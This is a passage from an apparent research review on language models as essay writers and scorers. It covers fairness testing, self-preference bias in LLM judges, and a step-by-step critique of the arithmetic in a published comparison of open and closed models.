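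Having several raters mark a sample of essays again reduces the noise in the scores. With nine raters as consistent as PERSUADE's, reliability would rise to about 0.96, and the spurious income gap in the table would shrink from 0.10 points to about 0.02. For TOEFL11, Gayed suggests either a second rating of some essays or access to the original ETS marks, which would show whether European writers really cluster near the top of each band. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the raters share. ASAP 2.0's raters had anti-bias training, yet the marks they gave still differed between racial groups of students, which could reflect unequal schooling, remaining bias or both. Recruiting some raters who share the students' background would at least show whether the gap depends on who is marking.

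Researchers can also test fairness without human marks by changing only the signs of group membership in an essay. Any change in the model's mark is then due to those signs. Burleigh and colleagues mention a study in which ChatGPT gave higher marks to students described as Black or White than to students described as Hispanic or whose race was not mentioned. Ch'ng and Chua cite one that swapped personal names in the training essays and found no apparent effect. Such tests need few essays because they compare each essay with itself. If the difference between paired marks has a standard deviation of 0.4 points, about 60 pairs are enough to estimate the average effect to within 0.1 points.

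Tests that label a writer's race may miss the bias that matters in practice, because scorers don't normally receive that information and the public corpora have names removed. Writing style is a more realistic signal, and *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it in place of labels. *Content vs. Form* (2026) uses rewritten PERSUADE essays to study how much of the income gap in scores comes from what students say and how much from how they say it. But changing an essay's style usually changes the score it deserves under a writing rubric. If a rewrite replaces errors typical of Korean speakers with errors typical of German speakers, somebody has to decide whether the two sets of errors are equally serious, which brings back the human judgment that the method was meant to avoid.

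Researchers can also check scores against outside measures of ability, such as a separate English test or later course grades. If students from two groups who got a 4 from the model later earn the same grades on average, the 4 means much the same for both groups. Making the same comparison with the raters' scores can show whether the raters, the model or neither treats the groups differently. But course grades come from teachers who may share the raters' preferences, and a multiple-choice test measures something other than writing, so a group may do better on one than on the other simply because it has had more practice at it.

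## Having models write the essays

Testing how well models write essays requires new marks, because a corpus has human marks only for the students' essays. The result can depend on who or what gives the new marks.

### Collecting the essays

In *When Automated Assessment Meets Automated Content Generation*, Bevilacqua, Oketch and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write essays for 68 prompts from ASAP and CLC-FCE. They kept their requests as close as they could to the wording the students were given and included no sample essays. They opened a new conversation for every essay so that one answer could not influence the next. They made a separate request for each option where the exam had let candidates choose among tasks, and ran each request ten times. This produced 1,537 essays by GPT-3.5 and 1,486 by GPT-4.

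Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, picked two GRE essay prompts at random and had ten models each write 100 essays per prompt. One prompt is about whether governments should refuse to fund research with unclear consequences, and the other is about whether understanding a society requires studying its major cities.

Two hundred essays on two prompts are only weak evidence of how a model would write on a third. Essays by one model on one prompt also resemble each other, so the hundredth adds very little information. With the same number of essays to mark, it would be better to collect ten on each of twenty prompts.

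Studies need a rule for essay length, because raters tend to give longer essays higher marks and models often write too much. In *SWIM*, Do, Kontak and Sachan (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, write on the ASAP prompts. Its essays had a median length of 304 words, compared with 167 for the students' essays. Zhong and colleagues added a sentence to the GRE prompts asking for about 500 words, the typical length of a GRE essay. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 wrote slightly over 500 words and Llama 3 8B averaged 460, while the first Llama model's essays varied greatly in length. A sensible limit is the students' average length for the same prompt, but the study should still report how long the models' essays were.

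Models also produce text that is not part of the essay. When a prompt asked for opinions or experiences, ChatGPT often put a disclaimer before its answer, which Bevilacqua and colleagues removed. Blind marking is impossible if such disclaimers are left in. Researchers should also remove notes to the user, offers to revise and formatting that no student would use. But if a model interrupts a story to say that it never had a childhood, they should count the essay as failed instead of editing it.

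GPT-4 refused two of the 68 prompts because it had no record of the book in question. Dropping refused prompts from only the refusing model's average would inflate that average if the prompts were hard. It is fairer to drop them for every writer and report the refusals separately.

For the Estonian grade 12 task of writing 400 words, Karjus and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 two of the students' source texts, on freedom of speech, hate speech and minorities. Prompts that ask for a personal story are harder to use with models. One of the ASAP prompts asks for a true story involving laughter, and a model has none, so it has to invent one or decline. Students may also invent theirs, and raters can't check. The stories can therefore be compared as writing, but their scores should be averaged separately from those of the arguments.

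The researcher must also decide whether to give the model the rubric. Karjus and colleagues rewrote their nine-part rubric as writing advice and included it. Zhong and colleagues left the rubric out to change the original prompts as little as possible. Leaving it out tests how the model writes by default, and including it tests how well the model can meet the rubric's criteria. Both choices are defensible, and students can usually read the rubric before an exam, but results from the two set-ups are not comparable.

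Model settings also affect the essays. Zhong and colleagues set the temperature to 0.4 wherever they could, and warned that the same temperature can produce different amounts of randomness in different models. With current models, a researcher should also turn off web search, because students don't have it in a timed test.

### Human marks for the models' essays

Zhong and colleagues gave their 2,000 essays to professional GRE raters, who marked them from 0 to 6 without knowing that models had written them. E-rater also scored the essays.

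| Writer | Raters' average | e-rater's average | Difference | Essays that raters marked 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | +0.30 | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | +0.65 | 61% |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 | +0.48 | 51% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.42 | 5.00 | +0.58 | 41% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 | +0.79 | 17% |
| Bard | 4.02 | 4.71 | +0.69 | 13% |
| Vicuna | 3.88 | 4.55 | +0.67 | 8% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.85 | 4.53 | +0.68 | 6% |
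| Koala | 3.79 | 4.45 | +0.66 | 3% |
| Llama | 1.82 | 4.04 | +2.22 | 0% |

On the GRE scale, a 4 is a competent analysis and a 5 is a generally thoughtful and well-developed one. The two best models scored between these levels overall, and only 6.5% of their essays got a 6. The models of mid-2024 therefore still had room to improve on this scale.

The difference between Gemini's and GPT-4o's average marks is too small to show which model writes better. Judging by the published percentages, each model's marks had a standard deviation of about 0.6. With 200 essays each, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.01 to 0.22, and it would be wider if it accounted for how the difference might vary on new essay prompts.

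e-rater overrated every model, but it put them in nearly the right order. Ranking the ten writers by the raters' averages and then by e-rater's changes only the order of Gemini and GPT-4o. For these models, e-rater was a decent guide to who wrote better and a poor guide to how well anyone wrote.

Zhong and colleagues say e-rater overrates the models' essays because it was developed on student essays. Its measures of features such as grammar and usage are good enough to mark students, but the models' essays combine nearly faultless language with shallow content. The published measurements fit this explanation fairly well. By e-rater's error measures, GPT-4o did about twice as well as students on mechanics (such as punctuation) and usage (such as articles), but hardly better on grammar. It also made more points and developed each one less, writing about twelve parts of 44 words each, while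 students wrote about eight parts of 73 words.

The first Llama's essays show the same weakness in an extreme form. Human raters gave 78% of them a 2 or less, but e-rater scored only 7% that low. The essays had the longest parts of any writer's, at about 84 words, and e-rater rewards long parts, as it did in Perelman's BABEL essays.

Zhong and colleagues used 200 student essays from 2021 to study language and detection, but they published no marks for them, so the study doesn't show how the models compare with students.

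In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three students of Korean language and literature marked 30 argumentative essays on a 100-point rubric. School students wrote six of the essays, and GPT-4o, Solar, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 wrote six each. The models' essays averaged 71.8 points and the school students' essays averaged 53.4.

Spelling and a suitably formal style accounted for 8.19 points of that gap. The models received full marks for spelling every time, and 70 of their 72 marks for style were also the maximum. The students had the highest average for creative content (4.44, against 0.56 to 2.78 for the models) and for natural Korean phrasing. However, the markers agreed poorly on both criteria, and there were only six student essays. The markers also knew that models had written some of the essays, had helped design the rubric after learning the sources of an earlier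 batch, and guessed the source of each essay as they marked it. Any opinion they held about machine writing could have affected the marks.

These models are old too. Karjus and colleagues used the newer GPT-4.1 to write essays, and Do and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but both teams scored the essays with programs. Human raters are still needed to measure how well the strongest current models write under an exam rubric.

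### Marks from scorers trained on students' essays

Bevilacqua and colleagues trained seven scoring programs only on student essays, using 15,437 from ASAP and CLC-FCE. They then compared the scores these programs gave to students' essays and to the 3,023 GPT essays. Two of the programs were transformers (BERT and its close relative RoBERTa), two were older neural networks, and three were feature-based.

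| Scorers | QWK with raters, ASAP | QWK with raters, CLC-FCE | Essays marked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, RoBERTa | 0.70–0.71 | 0.31–0.33 | GPT's, by 10–15% |
| Older neural networks | 0.68–0.69 | 0.09–0.10 | Students', by 26–32% |
| Feature-based | 0.57–0.62 | 0.05–0.15 | Students', by 10–15% |

The percentages in the last column come from the comparison with GPT-3.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, BERT scored the GPT-3.5 essays 0.78 on average and the students' essays 0.68.

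Bevilacqua and colleagues suggest that BERT and RoBERTa favor GPT text because it resembles the text they were trained on. All of these models learned from overlapping sources, including Wikipedia, books and web pages. To test the idea, the researchers examined attention, the weight BERT gives each word as it processes a text. BERT gave attention to some words that appeared only in GPT essays, such as "Bronte" and "antagonists", which it must have learned in its earlier training rather than from student essays.

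This is weak evidence that familiarity raised the marks. BERT's attention to a word doesn't show that the word raised the essay's score. For words that appeared in both kinds of essay, BERT's attention was mostly higher in the students' essays, which if anything suggests the opposite.

The plain alternative is that the GPT essays were better. Bevilacqua and colleagues come close to it when they suggest that the transformer scorers, being the most accurate, may also be the best at judging unfamiliar text, but they didn't test this. Several of their results support it:

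- On questions about a passage, all the scorers favored GPT. Marks there depend mostly on whether the answer contains the right points, and GPT-3.5 could probably supply them.
- The preference of the other scorers for students' writing is hard to trust. All the letters, comments and suggestions came from CLC-FCE, where those scorers hardly agreed with the raters at all.
- On ASAP, before any adjustment for length, most scorers gave the ChatGPT essays higher marks than raters had given the students.

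The statistical model also adjusts for essay length, which is reasonable because ChatGPT wrote more than the students did. But it assumes that length affects every scorer's marks equally. If BERT rewards length more than the feature-based scorers do, part of that difference will look like a bias toward GPT text.

One result supports the familiarity explanation. The transformer scorers' preference was smaller for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5, although GRE raters scored GPT-4 slightly higher (4.53 to 4.42). If the scorers responded only to quality, their preference for GPT-4 should have been at least as large. But the tasks were different, so this evidence is weak.

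Quality probably explains much of the gap, but measuring how much would require human marks for the GPT essays. Bevilacqua and colleagues collected none, partly because they worried that raters' attitudes to automation would bias the marks. Zhong and colleagues avoided that problem by not telling raters that AI was involved. With even a hundred human marks for GPT essays, a researcher could compare BERT's error on those essays with its error on student essays that received the same marks. Zhong and colleagues' GRE results suggest that BERT would make some error on the GPT essays, since e-rater overrated both good and bad model essays.

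### Self-preference

A prompted language model that marks essays may be marking some that it wrote. Karjus and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 20 essays and then mark them using their stricter scoring instructions. It gave the full 27 points to 19 of the essays and 26 points to the other one. None of the 764 students got full marks from both raters. With the same instructions, GPT-4.1 had given the students an average of 18.2, about four points more than the raters did.

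These marks could reflect excellent writing, lenient grading or a model's preference for its own text, and Karjus and colleagues caution against treating the result as a contest between the students and the model.

Recent studies differ on how common self-preference is, and even on its direction. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models. Eight favored their own text, nine marked it down and three did neither. LongCat-Flash-Chat favored its own text most strongly, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own down the most. One scorer's bias therefore can't be inferred from another's.

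It is also uncertain why models favor their own text. A model might recognize its own text, or it might favor any text with low perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns a high probability. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested both ideas with rubric marking, using a ratio that is above 1 when a model favors its own outputs. Among the texts with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was still 1.48 on coding tasks, but only 1.03 on medical questions. Low perplexity therefore can't be the whole cause, at least for code. On the coding tasks, the ratio rose to 1.88 for outputs that the model identified as its own. Neither the coding tasks nor the medical questions are much like essays.

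Telling a scorer who wrote a text can change the mark it gives. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten models judge sets of story constraints, which carry no writing style. Without labels, the models did not favor their own sets. Labeling a set as the judge's own raised its marks, and labeling it as another model's lowered them, regardless of the true source. Scoring instructions should never mention the writer.

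A scorer can also favor model-written text in general. In an experiment by Laurito and colleagues (2025), models chose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. Five models both wrote descriptions and chose between them. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed the 21,828 choices. The five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human-written ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

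The models showed no clear extra preference for their own text. For products, they chose their own descriptions 78.8% of the time and other models' descriptions 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of item, the difference was 1.9 percentage points, with an interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI services describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business. The data are public, but the five models date from 2024 or earlier, and choosing a product is a different task from marking an essay.

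If essay scorers behave the same way, the usual precaution of marking with another company's model will not help much, because that model may score machine prose just as highly.

### Every scorer marks every writer

A crossed design can separate these effects. Each model writes essays on the same prompts, then marks all the essays, including its own and the students'. Human raters mark a shared subset without knowing who wrote each essay. The table shows invented average marks on a scale of 1 to 6.

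| Writer | Model A marks | Model B marks | Model C marks | Raters mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.9 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Model B | 4.4 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Model C | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Students | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 3.1 |

Model C gives its own essays 4.3 and Model A's essays 4.4, so it seems to have no self-preference. But it is the most severe scorer, and the other two both mark its essays lowest among the models'. Żatuchin uses a formula that allows for both facts:

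mark = overall average + writer effect + scorer effect + own-model premium + noise

The premium applies only where the writer and the scorer are the same model. If every model scores every model's essays, the premium equals the average of the own-model cells minus the average of the other cells. Here the own-model cells (4.9, 5.1 and 4.3) average 4.77 and the other six average 4.47, so the premium is 0.30. Model C also shows the premium.

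The human marks show how much of the writer effect is quality. The model scorers put other models' essays 1.4 points above the students' (4.47 against 3.07), but the human raters put models' essays only 0.8 points above. The remaining 0.6 is the scorers' shared bias toward model text, which in this example is twice as large as self-preference. Oketch and colleagues lacked the column of human marks, so they could not separate this bias from better writing.

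*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, uses a simpler measure of self-preference that also holds the text fixed. It subtracts the rank a model gives its own answer from the average rank outside judges give that answer. A model therefore doesn't appear to favor itself just because it writes strong answers. But if the outside judges are also language models, any taste that all the models share cancels out, so this measure does not replace human raters.

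Several details decide whether the design works.

Żatuchin tests the premium by shuffling which scorer counts as each writer's own and checking how often a shuffle gives a premium at least as large as the real one. Three models allow only six arrangements, so the test can never reach significance at the 5% level. Four allow 24, which is barely enough. Adding models also improves detection more than adding text does. In his setting, five models with 200 choices per cell would detect a premium of five percentage points 66% of the time. Five models with 3,000 choices per cell would detect it 85% of the time, and ten models with 200 choices would detect it 92% of the time.

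A regression on the individual choices overstated the significance of the premium, giving an estimate nearly four times its standard error. The cells of the matrix varied far more than chance in the individual choices could explain. Having the same scorer mark more essays adds evidence about that scorer, but not about scorers in general.

**Related models.** Two models from the same company may prefer similar writing. Żatuchin reviews studies reporting that scorers favored related models' essays by 3 to 12 points, though the one related pair in his own data showed no such effect. A good matrix of writers and scorers includes several models from each of a few companies, and its analysis includes a separate term for related pairs.

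If scorers compare essays in pairs, the order of the essays can also bias the results. This position bias shifted individual cells in Żatuchin's data by up to 42 percentage points.

Scorers that avoid the ends of the scale will understate the gap between models and students unless the researcher first calibrates each scorer on the students' essays.

Scoring 100 essays from each of eight models and a set of students takes 7,200 requests. At the prices in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, that costs between about $2 and $52 if every scorer is an open-weight model. Human marks cost much more, so having people mark fifty essays per writer is a reasonable compromise. If marks have a standard deviation of 0.6, each writer's average is then uncertain by about 0.17 either way, which is precise enough to detect a shared preference of 0.6 points but not to separate two writers who are 0.1 apart.

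The raters should mark students' essays in the same batch as the models', so that they keep their usual standard. They may still guess that models wrote some of the essays. A simple program using e-rater's language features distinguished GPT-4o's essays from students' with 98.8% accuracy, and some people will notice the same differences. Researchers can easily ask the raters at the end whether they suspected anything.

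### What the average mark hides

Raters score essays one at a time, so their scores don't reflect whether a model makes the same points in every essay. Zhong and colleagues measured this similarity by converting each essay to a list of numbers representing its meaning and comparing pairs of essays by the same model on the same prompt. Essays by GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini, the three best writers, were especially alike in meaning. Essays by the first Llama, the worst writer, varied about as much as the students' essays did. Zhong and colleagues interpret high similarity as a sign that a model is keeping to the prompt. That may be right, but a teacher reading a hundred such essays would find them repetitive.

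Other kinds of writing show the same pattern. D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories by ten models with stories people had posted online for the same prompts. The models' stories were more alike than the people's, and neither a higher temperature nor instructions about what to avoid made much difference. Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, found that essay feedback and math questions written by models overlapped far more than those written by teachers and other human authors, and that asking the models for variety mostly changed surface features.

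Revision by a language model can make essays more alike in some ways and more varied in others. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini improve 1,375 student essays in three different ways. Variation in the essays' cohesion fell by 70% to 78%, but the range of viewpoints grew. With more specific instructions, depth of argument also became more varied instead of less. GPT-5 did the measuring, so these results depend on how it assesses variety. The paper also cites an analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays that counted the new ideas each additional essay contributed, a more intuitive measure. Human essays contributed more than GPT-4's.

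The practical way to compare a model with student writers is to compute the average similarity among its essays and among the same number of student essays on the same prompt. Counting the distinct arguments in each set is slower but easier to interpret.

The spread of marks is narrow as well. GRE raters gave a 4 to 82.5% of Llama 3 8B's essays, and a 4 or a 5 to 97.5% of GPT-4's. A single student might be equally consistent, but the narrow spread is a problem when someone wants the model to stand in for a whole class, for instance to write practice essays for training raters.

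Do and colleagues gave models an ASAP prompt and a set of target marks, such as a 2 for organization and a 4 for content, and asked for an essay that would earn those marks. A scorer trained on student essays then marked the results, and the researchers used QWK to measure how closely its marks matched the targets.

| Writer | Average QWK with the target marks |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions and five examples | 0.15 |
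| GPT-5.4, instructions and five examples | 0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, instructions and five examples | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on student essays | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned, then rewarded for matching the targets | 0.67 |

The first three rows show each model's best result. Without such training or any examples, Qwen2.5-7B wrote mostly strong essays whatever the target, and a quarter of them got the top mark.

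Both GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were better at varying what an essay said than how it was written. With detailed rubric descriptions and examples, Claude reached 0.70 on traits such as content and keeping to the prompt, but only 0.46 on traits such as organization and grammar. It also caricatured weak writers. When the target marks were low, it made about 13 capitalization errors per 100 words, while real students with low marks made fewer than one. Its sentences were short and simple, averaging 1.5 clauses. The real students averaged 3.2, presumably because weak writers often run their sentences together.

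Fine-tuned models had the opposite problem. Their sentences were about as complex as the students', but they made almost no grammatical errors and far too few spelling mistakes. Do and colleagues point out that an automated scorer can't replace human judgment of whether an essay reads like a student's. Their scorer had a QWK of 0.72 with human raters on student essays, but nobody checked how well it scored the models' imitations.

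Asking models to write like a particular age group doesn't work well either. In the Korean essays, students' marks rose by 21.5 points from elementary to high school, while the marks of models told to write at those levels rose by only about 5. With two student essays per level, the exact figures mean little, but the models' elementary school essays were plainly too good. Essays like these are a poor test of whether a scorer treats weak or young writers fairly, because such students don't write that way.

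## A published comparison examined step by step

Oketch and colleagues examined whether models that anyone can download perform as well as expensive commercial ones. Their March 2025 preprint covers nine models, and a longer version, presented that July at GEM, a workshop on evaluating generated text, covers eleven. They conclude that open models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 mark essays about as well as GPT-4, show no more bias, write essays that score as well, and cost up to 37 times less.

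The study uses nearly every approach available for this kind of comparison, and it reports enough detail for readers to redo much of the arithmetic, which changes several of the conclusions.

### The design

The comparison covered three closed models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o), five open models (Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 72B) and one open-source model, OLMo 2. The July version added the small Llama 3 8B, a model called Prometheus that was trained to evaluate other models' output, and a separate test on summarizing news articles.

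Each model marked the ASAP essays and the answers in CLC-FCE. The instructions gave the task and rating criteria as worded in the corpora, followed by the essay and a request for a mark on the original scale. Every model except OLMo 2 did this twice, once with no examples and once with three marked essays picked at random from the bottom, middle and top thirds of the scale. OLMo 2 worked only without examples because it could not take in enough text at once to include them. The researchers then converted the marks to a scale from 0 to 1.

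Each model also wrote 1,537 essays, ten for each task, using the method of Bevilacqua and colleagues, from the same laboratory. GPT-4 and GPT-4o each failed to answer one or two prompts. GPT-4's total of 1,486 matches the total in Bevilacqua and colleagues' study, so the essays may be the same. The models then marked each other's essays. Three-way analyses of variance tested which factors affected the marks and the scoring errors.

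### Two sets of agreement figures

In the preprint, Oketch and colleagues reported a QWK of 0.964 for GPT-4 and 0.970 for Llama 3 70B, with each model given three examples. Those figures would mean that both models agree with the raters far more closely than raters agree with each other.

In the same table, GPT-4's QWK is higher than its Pearson correlation of 0.553, and Llama 2 has a QWK of 0.961 but a correlation of 0.203. QWK can never exceed the Pearson correlation between the same two sets of marks, so the two columns must come from different numbers. The researchers probably calculated the correlations on the converted marks, but calculated QWK on the original marks with all the essay prompts pooled. Pooling raises a model's QWK if its marks merely follow the difference in scale between prompts, such as one marked out of 3 and another out of 60.

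The July version has two QWK columns for each corpus. On ASAP, the "macro QWK" column, which should hold the average of the per-prompt figures, shows 0.868 for GPT-4 and 0.947 for Llama 3 70B. The "QWK" column shows 0.246 and 0.357.

An appendix lists every model's QWK on each prompt, so the column headings can be checked. GPT-4's eight figures for ASAP range from 0.198 to 0.393 and average 0.246, and Llama 3's average 0.357. The low figures are therefore the per-prompt averages, and the column headings are swapped. The same is true for GPT-4 on FCE, where its 29 zero-shot figures average 0.541, the number in the plain "QWK" column. Oketch and colleagues don't describe the high figures as pooled, so this is an inference, but the figures are what pooling would be expected to produce.

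The table gives the per-prompt averages for the main models.

| | ASAP, no examples | ASAP, three examples | FCE, no examples | FCE, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.127 | 0.228 | 0.039 | 0.352 |
| GPT-4 | 0.269 | 0.246 | 0.541 | 0.378 |
| GPT-4o | 0.143 | 0.316 | 0.031 | 0.407 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.214 | 0.357 | 0.147 | 0.326 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.184 | 0.179 | 0.255 | 0.289 |
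| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.185 | 0.304 | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.179 | 0.203 | 0.015 | −0.007 |

On ASAP, the claim about open models holds up well. With examples, Llama 3 70B had a higher QWK than GPT-4 on seven of the eight prompts, and Qwen 2.5 also beat GPT-4 on average. Without examples, GPT-4 beat Llama 3 on six of the eight, so the result depends on whether the models are given examples, and possibly on which three essays are used.

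But none of these models marked ASAP essays well. Two human raters agree at about 0.75 on that corpus, and the formula based on length, vocabulary and grammatical errors reached 0.56 without using any marked essays. The open model's match with GPT-4 is less impressive because both did worse than the formula.

The claim mostly fails on FCE. Qwen 2.5, one of the two open models described in the abstract as comparable to GPT-4, had essentially no agreement with the examiners. Llama 3 was within 0.05 of GPT-4 when both had examples, but GPT-4 did best without examples, reaching 0.541, and no open model came near that with or without them. The abstract's claim covers only scoring with examples, so it leaves out GPT-4's best result.

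The FCE averages are also fragile. GPT-4's agreement on one prompt fell from 0.73 without examples to −0.81 with them, and on another prompt most of the models have a QWK of exactly −0.111, as one would expect if only a handful of essays answered it. With examples, the median, which is less sensitive to such prompts, is 0.47 for GPT-4 and 0.37 for Llama 3, and GPT-4 was ahead on 18 of the 29 prompts, behind on ten and tied on one. GPT-4's advantage on learners' essays is therefore probably larger than the averages suggest.

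### Errors too large for the scale

The error figures also changed between the two versions. In the preprint, GPT-4's mean squared error with examples was 0.052 over both corpora. In the July version it is 0.296 on ASAP and 0.347 on FCE, and no weighted average of those two gives 0.052.

On a scale from 0 to 1, a scorer that gave every essay 0.5 could never be wrong by more than 0.5, so its mean squared error could not exceed 0.25. If the July figure is right, GPT-4 did worse on ASAP than that scorer would have. On FCE, most of the models have a mean squared error larger than their mean absolute error. This can't happen if every error is below 1, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller, so some marks must have fallen outside the scale.

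Mismatched scales may be the cause. The paper gives the range of marks for the letters about computers as 1 to 6, although the official marks run from 2 to 12. It lists some FCE questions as marked out of 40 and others out of 5, whereas Yannakoudakis and colleagues describe a mark between 1 and 40 for every answer. If a model gave a mark out of 40 and the program divided it by 5, the error would be very large.

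Oketch and colleagues cite Qwen 2.5's lower squared error on ASAP (0.185 against 0.296) as evidence that it beats GPT-4, but that comparison is unsafe to rely on until someone explains the mismatch. The mismatch could also have lowered QWK on FCE, in which case Qwen's 0.003 might reflect a fault in processing the marks rather than the model's judgment. That would be more favorable to the open models.

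### What the variance table implies

The study's analysis of variance covers the type of prompt (such as argument, letter or story), the writer, the scorer, and combinations of these. For each source of variation, it gives an F-ratio, which is the mean square for that source divided by the residual mean square, the variation left after accounting for all the sources. Dividing a source's mean square by its F-ratio therefore gives the residual mean square.

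| Source of variation | Mean square | F-ratio | Implied residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt type | 916,900 | 62,074.90 | 14.77 |
| Writer | 288,144 | 19,507.59 | 14.77 |
| Scorer | 21,674 | 1,467.32 | 14.77 |
| Prompt type × writer | 81,787 | 5,537.07 | 14.77 |
| Prompt type × scorer | 4,355.04 | 294.84 | 14.77 |
| Writer × scorer | 31.26 | 2.12 | 14.75 |
| All three | 18.42 | 1.25 | 14.74 |

The variance of marks between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.25, the value when half are 0 and half are 1. The residual variance of 14.77 is about 59 times that and corresponds to a typical error of 3.8 points, more than the mark range of some ASAP prompts. The analysis must have used marks on their original scales, which mix stories marked out of 60 with short answers marked out of 3.

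The enormous effect of prompt type, then, comes mostly from the difference in scoring scales. If every essay in both corpora deserved 60% of the available marks and every scorer gave it that, the stories about laughter would average 36 and the answers about the cyclist 1.8. The analysis would show a huge difference between stories and short answers, even though writers and scorers had found neither type harder.

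The unequal scales also affect the other rows. If a model's essays outscore the students' by 20% of the scale, the gap is 12 points on the laughter prompt and 0.6 on the cyclist prompt. When the gaps are squared, the first counts 400 times as much as the second. The prompts with long scales therefore dominate the writer effect, and the interaction between prompt type and writer may only reflect that the same advantage equals more points on a longer scale.

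The test also treats prompts incorrectly. Oketch and colleagues describe a split-plot design, in which prompt type should be tested against the variation between prompts of the same type, because the study has only 68 prompts. But all seven F-ratios share one residual, so the table evidently tests prompt type against the variation between individual marks, as if each mark were independent evidence about stories or letters in general.

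The earlier study by Bevilacqua and colleagues also controlled for essay length and corpus. The 2025 model controls for neither, although language models tend to write longer essays than students and the two corpora have very different writers.

It is unclear which models are in the table. The text describes six models and the students as writers, but the table's degrees of freedom imply ten kinds of writer. They also imply nine scorers working with examples, although OLMo 2, one of the nine models, did no scoring with examples. The July version covers eleven models but reprints the March table with the same numbers.

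### The fairness test

The fairness analysis uses only FCE and compares scoring errors between "Asian" and "Non-Asian" writers, and between writers aged 25 or under and those over 25. Oketch and colleagues found little difference for most models and prompt types, but the gap reached 5% for commentaries and suggestions.

The age comparison has a sound basis, because the corpus gives an age bracket and the candidates' ages cluster around 16–20 and 26–30. The other comparison is harder to interpret, because the corpus records first language but not race, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers assigned writers to the two groups. They presumably used first language, so the test would compare, say, speakers of Korean and Thai with speakers of Spanish and Russian. Any difference could then come from the errors that speakers of those languages make in English.

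The groups are also small. *Contrastive Analysis with Predictive Power* (2016) uses 1,228 scripts, including 66 by Chinese speakers, 82 by Japanese speakers, 86 by Korean speakers and 63 by Thai speakers, 297 in total. Each script has two answers, and about half the answers are letters from the first question. The other half, around 1,230 answers, covers all the prompt types, so there may be 280 commentaries, about 70 of them by speakers of these four languages.

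If scoring errors have a standard deviation of 0.23 on the scale from 0 to 1, as the preprint's squared error for GPT-4 implies, then with 70 essays in one group and 210 in the other, the estimated gap is uncertain by about 0.06 either way. A real gap would have to be about 0.09 to have an 80% chance of being detected. An observed gap of 5% among commentaries could therefore be noise, and a real gap of that size could be missed. The test also can't show that the groups are treated alike. Even an observed gap of zero would fail an equivalence test with a margin of 0.05, because its 90% interval would run from −0.052 to 0.052. With the large group of first-question letters, the test could detect a gap of about 0.04.

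The comparison is meaningless for Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, which hardly agreed with the examiners on these essays. If a scorer's marks are unrelated to an essay's quality or its writer, the difference in its average error between two groups is just the difference between their average human marks. Overlapping lines on the chart would then show that the examiners had given both groups similar marks.

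Oketch and colleagues call the gaps "disparate impact" and consider them mild in legal and practical terms, citing their own earlier work. But that work, *Benchmarking Intersectional Biases in NLP* (Lalor, Yang and colleagues, 2022), defines disparate impact differently, as the share of a protected group that gets a positive outcome, such as a pass, divided by the share of the privileged group that does. Some regulations require that ratio to be at least 0.8.

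A scoring gap of 5% can break that rule. Suppose marks in both groups would have a standard deviation of 0.15 and half of each group would pass if they were marked alike. If a model marks one group 0.05 too low, only 37% of that group pass, and the ratio of pass rates is 0.74. If the exam were easier and 90% would pass, the same gap would lower the pass rate to 83%, and the ratio would be 0.92. So whether a 5% gap is mild depends on the pass mark.

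PERSUADE is a better corpus for studying race in the usual sense. The Hechinger Report described GPT-4o giving slightly lower marks to Asian American students in that corpus. This doesn't contradict the FCE result, because speakers of Korean or Thai who took a Cambridge exam in 2000 are a different group.

### Models marking models' essays

A table in the preprint shows the average marks, from 0 to 1, that five of the models gave to each other's essays and to essays written by people. Each row is a writer and each column is a scorer, and the marks are rounded to two decimal places.

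| Writer | GPT-4 marks | GPT-4o marks | Llama 3 70B marks | Qwen 2.5 marks | DeepSeek-R1 marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
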